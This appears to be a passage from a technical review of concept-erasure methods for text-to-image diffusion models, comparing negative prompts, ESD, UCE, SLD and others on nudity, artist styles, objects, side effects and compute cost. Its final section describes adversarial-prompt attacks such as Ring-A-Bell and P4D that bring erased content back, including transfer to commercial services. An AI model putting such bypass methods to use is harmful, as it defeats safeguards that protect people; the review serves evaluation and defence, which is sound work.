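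The judges also answered different questions. A person deciding whether an image could be a genuine McKernan may say no because the picture is clumsy or its subject is wrong. GPT-4o had to name a style, and a faint resemblance may be enough for that. An image with traces of the style could therefore get a low rating from people and still count as a failed erasure when GPT-4o judges it.

The prompts may also matter. "Art by [artist]" doesn't name a subject, but one of the prompts that Jain and colleagues show is for a "whimsical fairy tale scene" by McKernan. Naming a subject that an artist often painted can evoke the artist's style. *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) gives an example with SPM, a method that adds a small trained module to the model. After SPM erased "Van Gogh style", the prompt "A painting of starry night" still produced a picture in his style. The version of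 ESD used for styles changes the layers that respond to the prompt, and its training prompt is the artist's name, so it may have the same weakness. A negative prompt steers the image away from the style at every step, whichever words in the prompt evoked it.

A simpler possibility is that something went wrong with ESD in the later test. The edited model's images were as recognisable as the original's for van Gogh and more so for McKernan, as if the edit had no effect. That is hard to reconcile with the rater study or with the many sample images Gandikota and colleagues published. Neither team had both people and GPT-4o judge the same images, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Each team was also promoting its own method and found that its preferred approach did better.

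Jain and colleagues also asked 23 people to compare methods. For eight prompts, participants saw an image in van Gogh's style and three attempts to remove that style, none of which used a plain negative prompt. They chose the attempt that least resembled his style while still following the prompt. TraSCE, the team's own method, got 46 percent of the votes, SLD 36 percent and ESD 18 percent. This contradicts the earlier finding that ESD removes more style than SLD, but participants judged removal and faithfulness to the prompt together, so ESD may have lost votes on either count.

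*Six-CD* comes from a team with no removal method of its own to promote, and its results agree with the rater study. Ren and colleagues used CLIP to measure how closely each image matched the name of the erased style. The unmodified model scored 0.314, the negative prompt 0.276, UCE 0.249, SLD 0.228 and ESD 0.224. Lower scores mean less of the style, although CLIP would also give a low score to a badly formed image. Accidental outputs like those in I2P are rare with artists, since people who get a McKernan imitation have usually typed the name. When they have, the evidence slightly favours ESD over a negative prompt.

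### Implied concepts

Fuchi and Takagi treat the starry-night problem as a general one. With their benchmark, EraseEval, they tested 11 erasure methods on 18 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used a language model to write prompts that never name the concept, and kept those that still made the original model draw it, as "a landmark of Paris" can produce the Eiffel Tower. Many of the erased models still drew the concept when a prompt only implied it.

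The benchmark gives each method four scores between 0 and 1:

- how well the image reflects the rest of a prompt that names the erased concept
- how well the method copes with prompts that imply the concept
- how well images for unrelated prompts still match their text
- how realistic those unrelated images remain

Each of the first two scores is zero if the concept is still visible. The overall result is the geometric mean of the four scores, so one low score reduces it sharply. For example, three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 give 0.52, whereas their ordinary average is 0.70. Most of the methods preserved unrelated images well, and their weak results were on the first two scores. A test that only checks whether the concept is gone when the prompt contains its name would miss both problems.

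### Named objects and people

For objects and people, weight edits have a clear advantage. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) measured how well seven removal methods worked before attacking them. They used plain prompts such as "A photo of a golf ball" for the ten Imagenette classes and for the actors Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, with 500 images for each. The table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier still recognised the erased object or person, along with results from two other studies.

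| Method | Objects (Pham and colleagues) | Objects (Jain and colleagues) | Objects (Ren and colleagues) | Two actors (Pham and colleagues) | Celebrities (Ren and colleagues) | Copyrighted characters (Ren and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 77.9 | 78.2 | 93.4 | 90.9 | 94.1 | 97.0 |
| Negative prompt | 28.6 | 19.4 | 45.0 | 44.7 | 24.2 | 17.6 |
| SLD | 23.0 | – | 8.6 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 8.2 |
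| ESD | 0.2 | 12.6 | 8.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| UCE | 2.9 | 2.6 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The negative prompt removed the least in every column, and it left Brad Pitt recognisable in 43 percent of images. Pham and colleagues describe all seven methods as effective when a prompt names the concept, which is generous to the negative prompt.

The studies disagree sharply about particular objects, which the averages do not show. With a negative prompt, Pham and colleagues found a French horn in 62 percent of images, and Jain and colleagues found none. Both used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a ResNet-50 classifier, and their prompts differed only slightly ("A photo of a" against "Image of a"). For golf balls, the two studies agree to within half a percentage point. ESD's results also vary widely. It left a recognisable church in under 1 percent of images in the test by Pham and colleagues, but in 54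 percent in its developers' own test. Jain and colleagues reuse the developers' figures, and in their comparison the negative prompt removed more than ESD for four of the ten classes, including churches and parachutes.

These scores also depend on the classifier. Jain and colleagues warn that ResNet-50 may classify any aerial view as a parachute, so a few of the objects that a method seems to have failed to remove may not be in the images.

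### Does naming the concept weaken a negative prompt?

Guidance collapse could explain why negative prompts do poorly here, since the predictions for "A photo of a golf ball" and "golf ball" should be similar. This is an inference from the formula; none of these studies measured how much the two predictions differed on its object or celebrity prompts.

Some direct evidence comes from a single example. Jain and colleagues used "photo of a guitar" as the prompt and "guitar" as the negative prompt, and tracked the guided prediction through the denoising steps. The guided prediction stayed closer to the prediction for "guitar" with the standard formula than with unconditional anchoring, especially in the later steps.

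If the explanation is right, methods that start from the unconditional prediction should also cope better with named concepts. SLD does this, and it left the two actors recognisable in 5 percent of images, against 45 percent for the negative prompt. Pham and colleagues used SLD Medium, which removes less nudity on I2P than a negative prompt does, so SLD's advantage with the actors doesn't come from being stronger in general. TraSCE, which combines anchoring with a steering step, left 0.06 percent of the Imagenette objects recognisable, compared with 19.4 percent for the standard formula. The steering step may account for some of the difference, because Jain and colleagues didn't test the two parts separately on objects.

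Other results fit this explanation less well. In Pham and colleagues' study, SLD Medium was only slightly better than the negative prompt on objects, and it was worse on golf balls (60 percent against 45). In Chen and colleagues' single-word tests, the negative prompt "weapons" removed every unsafe image from prompts about weapons, even though the prompt and negative prompt shared the same concept. GPT-4o wrote those prompts around the keyword, and the extra detail may have kept the two predictions different. But even with Pham and colleagues' bare prompts, the negative prompt removed well over half of the objects, so any collapse must usually be partial.

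Guidance collapse is probably a large part of the reason, particularly for people. It also fits the nudity results, where the negative prompt did best on prompts that don't mention the subject and less well on explicit ones. If it is the main cause, operators can fix much of the weakness by changing the guidance formula, without editing the weights.

### A newer model and longer lists

Almost all of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. When Ren and colleagues repeated some of their tests on Stable Diffusion 3, the order changed again. Nudity appeared in 17 percent of images from the unmodified model, 7 percent with a negative prompt and 14 percent with ESD. The negative prompt also did better with celebrities, leaving 14 percent recognisable against 39 percent for ESD. ESD did better with objects, at 64 percent against 79 percent for the negative prompt, but had no effect on copyrighted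 characters. The figures for celebrities, characters and objects all match fractions of 28 images, so they are only a rough guide. Still, they suggest that ESD's success with named concepts doesn't necessarily carry over to a new model.

The number of concepts being removed makes a larger and more reliable difference. When Ren and colleagues removed more than 50 celebrities or characters at once, negative prompts and SLD lowered the detection rate by 20 percent or less. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a negative prompt left 21 percent of images recognisable when it named one copyrighted character and 81 percent when it named 100. With SLD, that share rose from 8 to 75 percent. UCE left under 1 percent recognisable with all 100 characters erased.

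Ren and colleagues attribute this to the text encoder, which accepts only a limited amount of text, so a list of 100 names doesn't fit. Computing a separate prediction for each name avoids the limit but makes generation far too slow. An operator could instead check which listed names appear in a user's prompt and put only those in the negative prompt. This would keep the negative prompt short, but it would miss characters whom the user describes without naming. An operator who has already found the matching names could also just block the request.

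## What each method costs in other content, image quality and computing time

In the comparison by Jain and colleagues, SalUn left one nude image across 4,703 prompts, but it damaged ordinary images more than any other method tested. They measured this damage by setting up each method to remove nudity and computing FID on 10,000 images generated from harmless COCO captions. FID scores are comparable only within a study.

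| Method | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 16.71 | 0.304 |
| MACE | 16.80 | 0.287 |
| Receler | 17.13 | 0.301 |
| Anchored negative prompt with steering | 17.41 | 0.299 |
| RECE | 17.74 | 0.302 |
| UCE | 17.99 | 0.302 |
| ESD | 18.18 | 0.302 |
| Negative prompt | 18.33 | 0.301 |
| AdvUnlearn | 18.77 | 0.286 |
| SAFREE | 19.32 | 0.301 |
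| SLD Medium | 21.17 | 0.298 |
| SLD Max | 28.75 | 0.284 |
| SalUn | 44.20 | 0.262 |

The negative prompt and ESD produce images of nearly the same quality, so quality is no reason to choose one over the other. SLD does surprisingly badly, given that its developers wanted it to change less of the image than a negative prompt does. At Medium strength it removed less nudity than the negative prompt and raised the FID almost three times as much. Gandikota and colleagues measured FIDs of 18.71 for SLD Medium and 25.29 for SLD Max, higher than the 16.90 and 18.76 that SLD's developers had reported.

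MACE appears to cause almost no loss of realism as measured by FID, but its CLIP score fell noticeably, which means its images match their captions less well than before.

These rankings may not hold for other models. On FLUX.1-dev, a newer model from Black Forest Labs, UCE raised the FID from 20.41 to 30.71, while anchoring with steering raised it only to 21.41.

### What a stronger setting costs

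Most methods have a strength setting, and raising it damages more unrelated content. Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity with ESD at three strengths, then used each edited model to generate 1,000 images of each Imagenette class.

| Erasure strength (η) | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Increasing nudity removal from 88 to 92 percent more than doubled the damage to images of golf balls, churches and other unrelated subjects. On COCO captions, the FID was 13.68 at the lowest strength, slightly better than the unmodified model's 14.50, and 17.27 at the middle strength. The CLIP score hardly changed.

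*Obliviate* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in autoregressive image models, which build an image piece by piece instead of denoising it. In the Liquid model, a moderate strength of 2 to 3 removed much of the concept and kept the FID close to the original. In the EMU3-Gen model, higher strengths removed more of the concept but made the FID much worse.

Steering during sampling also reduces image quality. When Jain and colleagues raised the guidance scale from 7.5 to 20 with a negative prompt, the FID rose from 18.33 to 25.33. When they instead added guidance from the NudeNet detector at every step, the FID reached 51.67, which is worse than SalUn's.

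### Other objects and other artists

The Imagenette test can show damage to particular things that COCO captions miss. With each method removing one class at a time, the classifier's average accuracy on the other nine classes was:

- 78.2 percent for the unmodified model
- 79.8 percent with UCE and 78.5 percent with RECE
- 63.2 percent with ESD
- 56.9 percent with a negative prompt
- 55.8 percent with anchoring and steering

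Jain and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness of their method that accuracy on the other classes fell to 55.8 percent, but a plain negative prompt alone causes nearly all of this drop. Each of the ten negative prompts lowered accuracy on the other classes by 13 to 29 percentage points. Confusion between similar objects probably doesn't explain the loss, because some of the prompts should then have had almost no effect.

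The guidance formula is a more likely cause. Ordinary guidance amplifies the difference between "church" and an empty prompt. With "golf ball" as the negative prompt, guidance instead amplifies the difference between "church" and "golf ball", even though the original prompt doesn't mention golf balls. Anchoring changes the starting point but keeps that difference, which would explain why it does no better here.

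Jain and colleagues seem to have reused the unmodified model's scores from Gandikota and colleagues. That makes the comparison less direct, but Pham and colleagues measured almost the same average themselves. The results for UCE and RECE need more caution because their lists of concepts to preserve may have included the nine test classes. If so, their high scores are weak evidence that these methods preserve unlisted objects.

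Negative prompts also did more damage to other artists' styles than ESD or UCE did. With van Gogh removed, GPT-4o recognised Picasso, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio in 95 percent of images from the unmodified model, 91 percent with UCE, 89 percent with ESD and 83 percent with a negative prompt. With Kelly McKernan removed, every method stayed within about four points of the unmodified model's 67 percent. Raters in the study by Gandikota and colleagues looked at images in the style of artists who had not been removed, and were more likely to take ESD's images for genuine work than those made with SLD or a negative prompt.

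### Concepts close to the erased one

Removing cats may also damage tigers. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built a benchmark called EraseBench to measure this. It has over 100 concepts, related in four ways:

- objects that look alike, such as cats and tigers
- artists with similar styles, such as van Gogh and Cézanne
- members of one category, such as goldfish and koi
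- things that people often mention together, such as the sun and the moon

The concepts come from language models and ImageNet's category tree, excluding any that image models couldn't generate well. Each concept has more than ten prompts, with ten images per prompt. The table shows the percentage of images in which CLIP recognised the prompt's concept.

| Method | Erased object | Look-alike objects | Erased artist | Similar artists | Other half of a pair |
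|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 87 | 85 | 72 | 69 | 89 |
| UCE | 42 | 83 | 21 | 61 | 86 |
| MACE | 16 | 66 | 20 | 49 | 71 |
| ESD | 25 | 66 | 15 | 40 | 71 |
| AdvUnlearn | 9 | 64 | 15 | 27 | 65 |
| Receler | 8 | 65 | 9 | 23 | 58 |

UCE did the least damage, but it left the erased object recognisable in 42 percent of images. Receler removed the most and badly damaged the styles of similar artists, although its FID on COCO captions was among the best. If a developer removes an artist's style at her request, the model could therefore lose several of her colleagues' styles too.

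Images that still show the right thing often look worse after erasure. Erasing "cat" with UCE, MACE or AdvUnlearn lowered an automatic score for visible flaws (higher is better) from 88 to between 72 and 75. Eleven people who compared pairs of images also judged the unmodified model's images better and less distorted than UCE's.

Listing the neighbours as concepts to preserve helps only partly. When Amara and colleagues added tigers, panthers and other related animals to the list, the edited model drew them better, though still with some distortion. The more related concepts they listed, however, the more the erased cat reappeared. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) criticises such methods in general for encouraging preservation through penalties during training instead of building it into the edit. SPEED builds preservation into the edit, but only for the concepts it keeps on its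 list.

EraseBench doesn't test negative prompts, SLD or filters. Jain and colleagues tried two of its examples: they removed "koala" and asked for a sloth in a bow tie, then removed "Sun" and asked for the moon. SLD and SAFREE distorted the sloth and visibly altered the moon, while anchoring with steering kept both close to the original. Two examples are weak evidence, and neither includes a plain negative prompt. The Imagenette results give little reason to expect a plain negative prompt to preserve related concepts.

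### Colours and materials that move to another object

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested related concepts more systematically. Its benchmark, SEE, has 64 prompts for each of 79 everyday objects, covering every combination of an optional size, colour and material, from "car" to "small red wooden car". There are 5,056 prompts in total, with four images for each. The paper tested six erasure methods (UCE, RECE, MACE, ESD, AdvUnlearn and SPM) but no negative prompts.

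In 92 percent of the unmodified model's images, CLIP recognised the concepts that erasure should preserve. This fell to 67 percent with UCE and to between 53 and 58 percent with the other five methods. The drop was largest for concepts closest to the erased one. For example, four edited models could not draw a blue chair after "blue couch" was erased. UCE's 67 percent is hard to reconcile with its perfect results on Imagenette, unless the list of preserved concepts explains the difference.

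The edits were too narrow as well as too broad. Models edited to erase "vehicle" still drew cars and buses almost as often as before.

Saha and colleagues also tested whether erasing an object causes its attributes to appear on other objects. After erasing "couch", they gave the models prompts such as "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant". Often the couch disappeared and the plant turned blue. The second object took on the attribute 35 percent of the time with the unmodified model, and between 52 percent (UCE) and 61 percent (SPM) of the time with the edited models. Cross-attention maps suggest that this happens because the attention for the attribute shifts to another object. After the team erased "bench", for example, the attention for "wooden" moved to a bird, and the model drew a wooden bird.

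A negative prompt also leaves the word "blue" in the user's prompt, so the same thing could happen, but someone would have to test it.

Ren and colleagues also measure how much of the harmless part of a prompt survives. They write each prompt in two versions, such as "Mickey Mouse is eating a burger" and the same text without the name. They generate an image from the first version and use CLIP to compare it with the second. In one example, the fine-tuning method SDD removed Iron Man from a scene by a lake along with the fireworks he was watching, whereas a filter that refuses the prompt loses the whole scene.

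### Many concepts at once

In the test by Ren and colleagues, UCE erased 100 copyrighted characters almost completely. To measure how such a large edit affects other content, Li and colleagues erased 10, 50 and then 100 celebrities and checked whether a face detector still recognised 100 others.

| Method | Others recognised after erasing 10 (%) | After 50 (%) | After 100 (%) | CLIP score on COCO after 100 | Time to erase 100 |
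|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 26.5 | – |
| UCE | 71 | 32 | 21 | 13.5 | 2 seconds |
| MACE | 88 | 84 | 80 | 24.8 | 29 minutes |
| SPEED | 89 | 88 | 86 | 26.2 | 5 seconds |

All three methods left 6 percent or less of the erased celebrities' images recognisable, but UCE did so by severely damaging the model. Its CLIP score on everyday captions roughly halved, so the pictures had little to do with the text. UCE may have done similar damage when it successfully erased 100 characters. (CLIP scores here are on a scale 100 times larger than in the first table.)

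Li and colleagues, who developed SPEED, report a much worse result for UCE than the earlier finding that it could erase about 100 artists before quality suffered. Celebrities may be harder to separate than artists, or a longer list of preserved concepts might have helped. But the damage begins with far fewer than 100 concepts. When Li and colleagues erased only Snoopy, the FID between Pikachu images from before and after the edit was 19 with UCE and 17 with SPEED. When they also erased Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob, it rose to 29 with UCE and 21 with SPEED.

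The results also depend on how a developer groups the concepts. Amara and colleagues found fewer visible flaws in related images after erasing a concept together with its synonyms than after erasing it alone, but adding unrelated concepts did not help. Saha and colleagues removed couches more reliably by erasing variants such as "red couch" and "large couch" one after another than by erasing all the variants at once.

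Negative prompts do not work for long lists of concepts because the text encoder has room for only a few names. Jain and colleagues combined two concepts in one negative prompt on FLUX.1-dev and noticed no extra loss of quality, but they give only a few examples.

### When training pays for itself

A plain negative prompt adds no computing time, because it only replaces the unconditional prediction. Jain and colleagues timed 50-step images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one A100 processor:

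| Method | Seconds per image | Extra seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance or negative prompt | 5.45 | 0 |
| Anchored negative prompt | 6.80 | 1.35 |
| SLD | 6.81 | 1.36 |
| SAFREE | 6.90 | 1.45 |
| Anchored, with steering | 14.29 | 8.84 |

A third prediction therefore adds about 25 percent to the computing time. At this rate, one image would take about 140 seconds if an operator computed a separate prediction for each of 100 names.

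Most weight edits take time once, and the model then runs at its usual speed. An edit breaks even with a method that slows down generation after a number of images equal to the editing time divided by the seconds that method adds per image. ESD takes about 4,500 seconds for one concept, so it breaks even against SLD after about 3,300 images and against anchoring with steering after about 500. MACE takes 29 minutes for 100 celebrities, so it breaks even after about 1,300 images against SLD and 200 against anchoring with steering. SPEED breaks even against SLD by the fourth image. A plain negative prompt adds no time per image, so none of these edits breaks even against it.

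These estimates are rough because the timings come from different studies and machines, but ESD clearly takes the least computing time for a large service. At 100,000 images a day, SLD would add about 38 hours of processor time daily and steering about 246 hours, whereas training ESD takes a little over an hour once. Someone who makes a few hundred pictures at home would use less processor time with SLD than by training ESD.

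The calculation leaves out the work of checking an edited model for damage, which a developer has to repeat whenever the list changes. Jain and colleagues also suggest running the steering step only when a detector finds signs of the unwanted concept. Since most requests are harmless, this could avoid most of the computing time that steering adds.

### Who gets to use the negative prompt

Using the negative prompt to erase a concept interferes with users' other uses for it, which was one of the objections Schramowski and colleagues raised.

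The operator could add the safety terms to the user's negative prompt. This takes no extra computing time, but both lists then share a single noise prediction and the text encoder's limited input length, so a long user list might weaken the safety terms or push them past the limit.

A separate prediction for the safety text avoids the conflict, but it takes about as much extra time as SLD, so ESD would again make up for its training time after roughly 3,300 images. For a hosted service that offers users a negative prompt, this is an argument for weight editing, which leaves that field free and adds no time per image.

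A compromise that takes less computing time is to check the user's prompt and add the safety prediction only when it seems likely to be needed. Most users would keep their negative prompt and the usual speed, and harmless images would not be damaged as they were in the Imagenette test. But any unsafe prompt that the check misses would get no protection.

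## What happens when users craft prompts to bring the concept back

A user who controls only the prompt and wants a forbidden image can keep rewording the request, or use a program to search for wording that gets past the defence. The resulting adversarial prompt doesn't have to name the concept.

Adversarial prompts can change which defence looks best. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack, also called Ring-A-Bell, and used it to make adversarial versions of 95 I2P prompts that often produce nudity. On the original prompts, 4 percent of images showed nudity with a negative prompt and 13 percent with ESD. On the adversarial versions, the figures were 35 and 36 percent, so the negative prompt lost almost all of its advantage. SLD Max went from the lowest rate of the three, 2 percent, to the highest,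 42 percent.

### The adversarial prompt sets

Most studies reuse the same four published sets of adversarial prompts for nudity. Their makers relied on different kinds of access.

| Prompt set | Access its makers needed | Number of prompts | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | A text encoder, but not the target model | 95 in each of three lengths | Whether text with the right embedding brings the concept back |
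| MMA-Diffusion | No view inside the target model | 1,000 | Whether prompts designed to evade filters also defeat other defences |
| P4D | The weights of a protected and an unprotected model | 151 | Whether a prompt can make the protected model predict the same noise as the unprotected one |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | The weights of the edited model | 142 | Whether the edited model's own ability to classify images can guide a search for prompts that restore the concept |

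*Prompting4Debugging* (Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced P4D. Both P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk need the model's weights, so a user who can only send prompts to a hosted model can't run them on it. However, prompts found on a public model may also work on a hosted one. Chin and colleagues tested this with prompts that had worked against all four protected models in their study. Of these prompts, 31 percent produced nudity on Midjourney, a commercial service, and 9 percent on OpenAI's DALL·E 3.

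The prompts don't depend much on a particular seed either. When the same team retried each prompt with ten new seeds, the prompts that had brought the concept back despite ESD or a negative prompt did so again with more than seven of the ten on average.

### Attack success on nudity

Jain and colleagues compared most of the methods in this report on all four sets. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) later retested many of these methods in *Concept Removal Guidance*. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with Jain and colleagues' figure first and Choi and colleagues' second. "Anchored, with steering" is TraSCE, the repaired negative prompt.

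| Method | Ring-A-Bell, 16 tokens | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 94 / 93 | 96 / 95 | 99 / 85 | 70 / 66 |
| Negative prompt | 35 / 21 | 44 / 45 | 24 / 34 | 8 / 18 |
| Anchored, with steering | 2 / 17 | 17 / 49 | 4 / 29 | 1 / 13 |
| SLD Medium | 92 / 96 | 66 / 95 | 68 / 91 | 33 / 68 |
| SLD Max | 42 / 79 | 52 / 89 | 36 / 79 | 9 / 51 |
| SAFREE | 56 / 51 | 36 / 61 | 41 / 53 | 11 / 28 |
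| ESD | 36 / 2 | 13 / 24 | 9 / 15 | 15 / 30 |
| UCE | 13 / 16 | 18 / 36 | 30 / 30 | 10 / 12 |
| MACE | 0 / 14 | 0.5 / 13 | 3 / 16 | 3 / 16 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0 / – | 0 / – | 0 / – | 0 / – |

In the first study, the negative prompt and ESD differ by one prompt on the 16-token Ring-A-Bell set and by no more than about two percentage points on the two sets of longer prompts. ESD is much better on MMA-Diffusion and P4D, but the negative prompt is better on UnlearnDiffAtk. The order on MMA-Diffusion, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk is the same in the second study.

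Jain and colleagues report an attack success rate of 36 percent for ESD on Ring-A-Bell, while Hsu and colleagues report 2 percent. Jain and colleagues took their figure from the Ring-A-Bell paper, along with those for the unmodified model, SLD and the negative prompt. Hsu and colleagues trained their own copy of ESD, so the two figures may come from different versions. This makes the near-tie between ESD and the negative prompt on Ring-A-Bell unreliable.

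The disagreement about the repaired negative prompt matters more. Jain and colleagues found that it stopped most of the attacks that got past an ordinary negative prompt. Choi and colleagues later found it only slightly better than the ordinary one on three sets and slightly worse on MMA-Diffusion. The nudity detector can't explain the difference, because they required a higher confidence score before counting an image as nude, which should have lowered the attacks' success rates.

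The sampler explains part of the gap. For the results in the table, Choi and colleagues used a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step. With one that adds no fresh noise, the repaired method's rate fell to 14 percent on P4D and 4 percent on UnlearnDiffAtk, but was still 55 percent on MMA-Diffusion. Choi and colleagues also used different words in the negative prompt.

The two teams also define a negative prompt differently. Choi and colleagues start from the prompt prediction and subtract a multiple of the difference between the negative and unconditional predictions. If the unconditional prediction is 0, the negative prediction is 0.8, the prompt prediction is 1 and the multiple is 1, the result is 1 − (0.8 − 0) = 0.2. Ordinary guidance at a scale of 7.5 turns this into 1.5, and the anchored rule also gives 1.5. If Choi and colleagues used settings like these, their version of the negative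 prompt already included half of the repair, and the two methods differed only in the steering step.

Jain and colleagues had a similar problem, as they couldn't reproduce all the results that SAFREE's developers had published. Each of these teams was also comparing older methods with a new one of its own. The safest conclusion is that the repair can help a great deal in the set-up its developers chose, but the benefit may not carry over to other set-ups.

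The new method from Choi and colleagues, Concept Removal Guidance, had the lowest success rate on five of their six sets, counting the three Ring-A-Bell lengths separately. At each denoising step, it estimates how strongly the image shows the unwanted concept:

concept score = (prompt prediction − unconditional prediction)² − (prompt prediction − negative prediction)²

With the numbers above, the score is 1² − 0.2² = 0.96, which is high because the prompt prediction is far from the unconditional one and close to the negative one. If the prompt prediction were −0.5, the score would be 0.25 − 1.69 = −1.44. The full method also takes earlier steps into account. It leaves the prediction alone if the score is below a threshold, and otherwise pushes it away from the concept in proportion to how far the score exceeds the threshold. Attacks succeeded 1 percent of the time on the 16-token Ring-A-Bell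 set, 3 percent on P4D and 16 percent on MMA-Diffusion.

### Violence

Hsu and colleagues also made adversarial versions of 250 violent prompts from I2P and used Q16 to judge the images. In the last column of the table, an attack counts as successful if any of three adversarial versions of the same prompt worked.

| Method | Original prompt (%) | One adversarial version (%) | Any of three versions (%) |
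|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 60 | 96 | 99.6 |
| Negative prompt | 28 | 80 | 95 |
| SLD Medium | 34 | 76 | 97 |
| SLD Strong | 21 | 50 | 80 |
| SLD Max | 16 | 19 | 40 |
| ESD | 42 | 54 | 86 |

The negative prompt was better than ESD on the original prompts but much worse on the adversarial ones. Only SLD Max held up against a single attempt, and it still failed for two in five prompts when the attacker had three tries.

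Jain and colleagues reused the figures in the last column and added results of 90 percent for UCE, 89 percent for RECE and 50 percent for their repaired negative prompt. They describe the test set as 750 separate prompts. If they counted each of their own images separately, the methods they added had an advantage, because the older methods were counted as failing if any of three images was violent. They treat the violence results as only indicative, because violence is loosely defined and the detector makes mistakes.

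Choi and colleagues tested only inference-time controls on violence, and reported results separately for three sets of adversarial prompts. Attacks succeeded 63 to 76 percent of the time against a negative prompt and 54 to 68 percent against the repaired version. They succeeded less often against methods that adjust how strongly they steer away from the concept at each step, with rates of 35 to 40 percent for Dynamic Negative Guidance and 25 to 30 percent for Concept Removal Guidance.

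### Training against adversarial prompts

Adversarial prompts also bring back erased objects. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) erased each of the ten CIFAR10 object classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated 150 images per class with plain prompts such as "a photo of" the object, then repeated the test with versions of those prompts made by Ring-A-Bell. The table shows the percentage of images in which an object detector still found the erased object.

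| Method | Plain prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| ESD | 26.5 | 66.7 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 36.9 |
| Receler | 15.0 | 14.8 |

The attack made no difference to Receler, which was trained to resist adversarial prompts. ESD and UCE, which have no such training, became much less effective. Weng and colleagues didn't test a negative prompt.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, suggest why adversarial prompts can bring a concept back after ordinary erasure. They used ESD to erase "nudity" and measured how much the model's noise predictions changed for related words. The predictions for "nudity" and "naked" changed a lot, but those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" changed much less. The edit had removed only some of a group of related meanings, and an adversarial prompt could still use the rest.

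Adversarial training searches for inputs that still produce the erased concept and trains the model against those too. This makes the model resistant to many ways of expressing the concept, including some that no developer would have thought to list.

Searching for embeddings that bring the concept back takes a lot of computing time, because every step has to run the image model. Developers save time by testing each candidate embedding on fewer noisy images, but this makes the search worse. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared searches that used 100, 10 and 1 noisy images in total, on models from which van Gogh's style, nudity or churches had been only partly erased. The embeddings from the largest search produced images that matched the concept best, with an average CLIP score of 26.2, compared with 25.0 for 10 noisy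 images and 23.8 for one. A weak search can miss part of the concept, and the model then never learns to suppress that part.

AdvUnlearn searches with few samples. Yin and colleagues use only one, but add a term that keeps the embedding close to the concept's meaning, as measured by the original text encoder. Adding this term recovered about 40 percent of the quality lost by using one sample instead of 100. Their whole method takes four minutes per concept.

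Robust erasure also tends to damage similar concepts. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, report that existing methods can preserve everyday scenes well but still damage closely related concepts, so erasing Barack Obama may spoil images of Will Smith. This fits the EraseBench results, where the two adversarially trained methods, Receler and AdvUnlearn, did the most damage to the styles of similar artists. A search that finds every prompt that can produce one celebrity will probably also find some that produce others.

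### Fixed prompts and adaptive attacks

A fixed set of prompts works best against the defences it was built to beat. Chin and colleagues measured this by searching for prompts that beat one defence and then trying them on the others. Each row of the table shows how often the prompts found against one defence succeeded against each of the three defences.

| Defence attacked during the search | Success against ESD (%) | Success against SLD Max (%) | Success against a negative prompt (%) |
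|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100 | 95 | 62 |
| SLD Max | 18 | 100 | 31 |
| Negative prompt | 41 | 71 | 100 |

The ranking of ESD and the negative prompt depends on which one the search targeted. A benchmark made from the first row would make the negative prompt look safer, and one made from the last row would favour ESD. The published P4D set came from attacks on ESD and SLD, so its results may overstate the safety of negative prompts and every later method.

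ESD also scores surprisingly well on P4D, at 9 percent in one study and 15 percent in the other, even though the attack targeted ESD. Perhaps most of the prompts were found by attacking SLD, and such prompts rarely work on ESD. Or perhaps prompts found on one trained copy of ESD often fail on another.

An adaptive attack avoids this problem by searching for new prompts against each defence. Chin and colleagues tested four defences this way, starting in each case from nudity prompts that the defence had handled safely. The attack succeeded for 67 percent of the prompts against ESD, 55 percent against SLD Strong, 53 percent against SLD Max and 41 percent against a negative prompt. On this evidence, a negative prompt resists adaptive attacks better than ESD does.

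However, that comparison favours the negative prompt in two ways. The negative prompt ran on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had removed explicit images from the training data, while the other defences ran on version 1.4. It also seems to hinder the search for attack prompts more than it protects the model. When Chin and colleagues turned it off during the search and back on for the final test, the success rate of one version of their attack rose from 20 to 32 percent. They compare this to a known problem in AI security, where a defence looks strong because it disrupts the attacker's calculations. With this change and a wider range of prompt lengths, the attack succeeded for 60 percent of prompts against the negative prompt and 78 percent against ESD.

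Adding previously found adversarial prompts to the negative prompt halved a new attack's success rate in one test, from 20 to 10 percent, but lowered it only from 28 to 25 percent in another.

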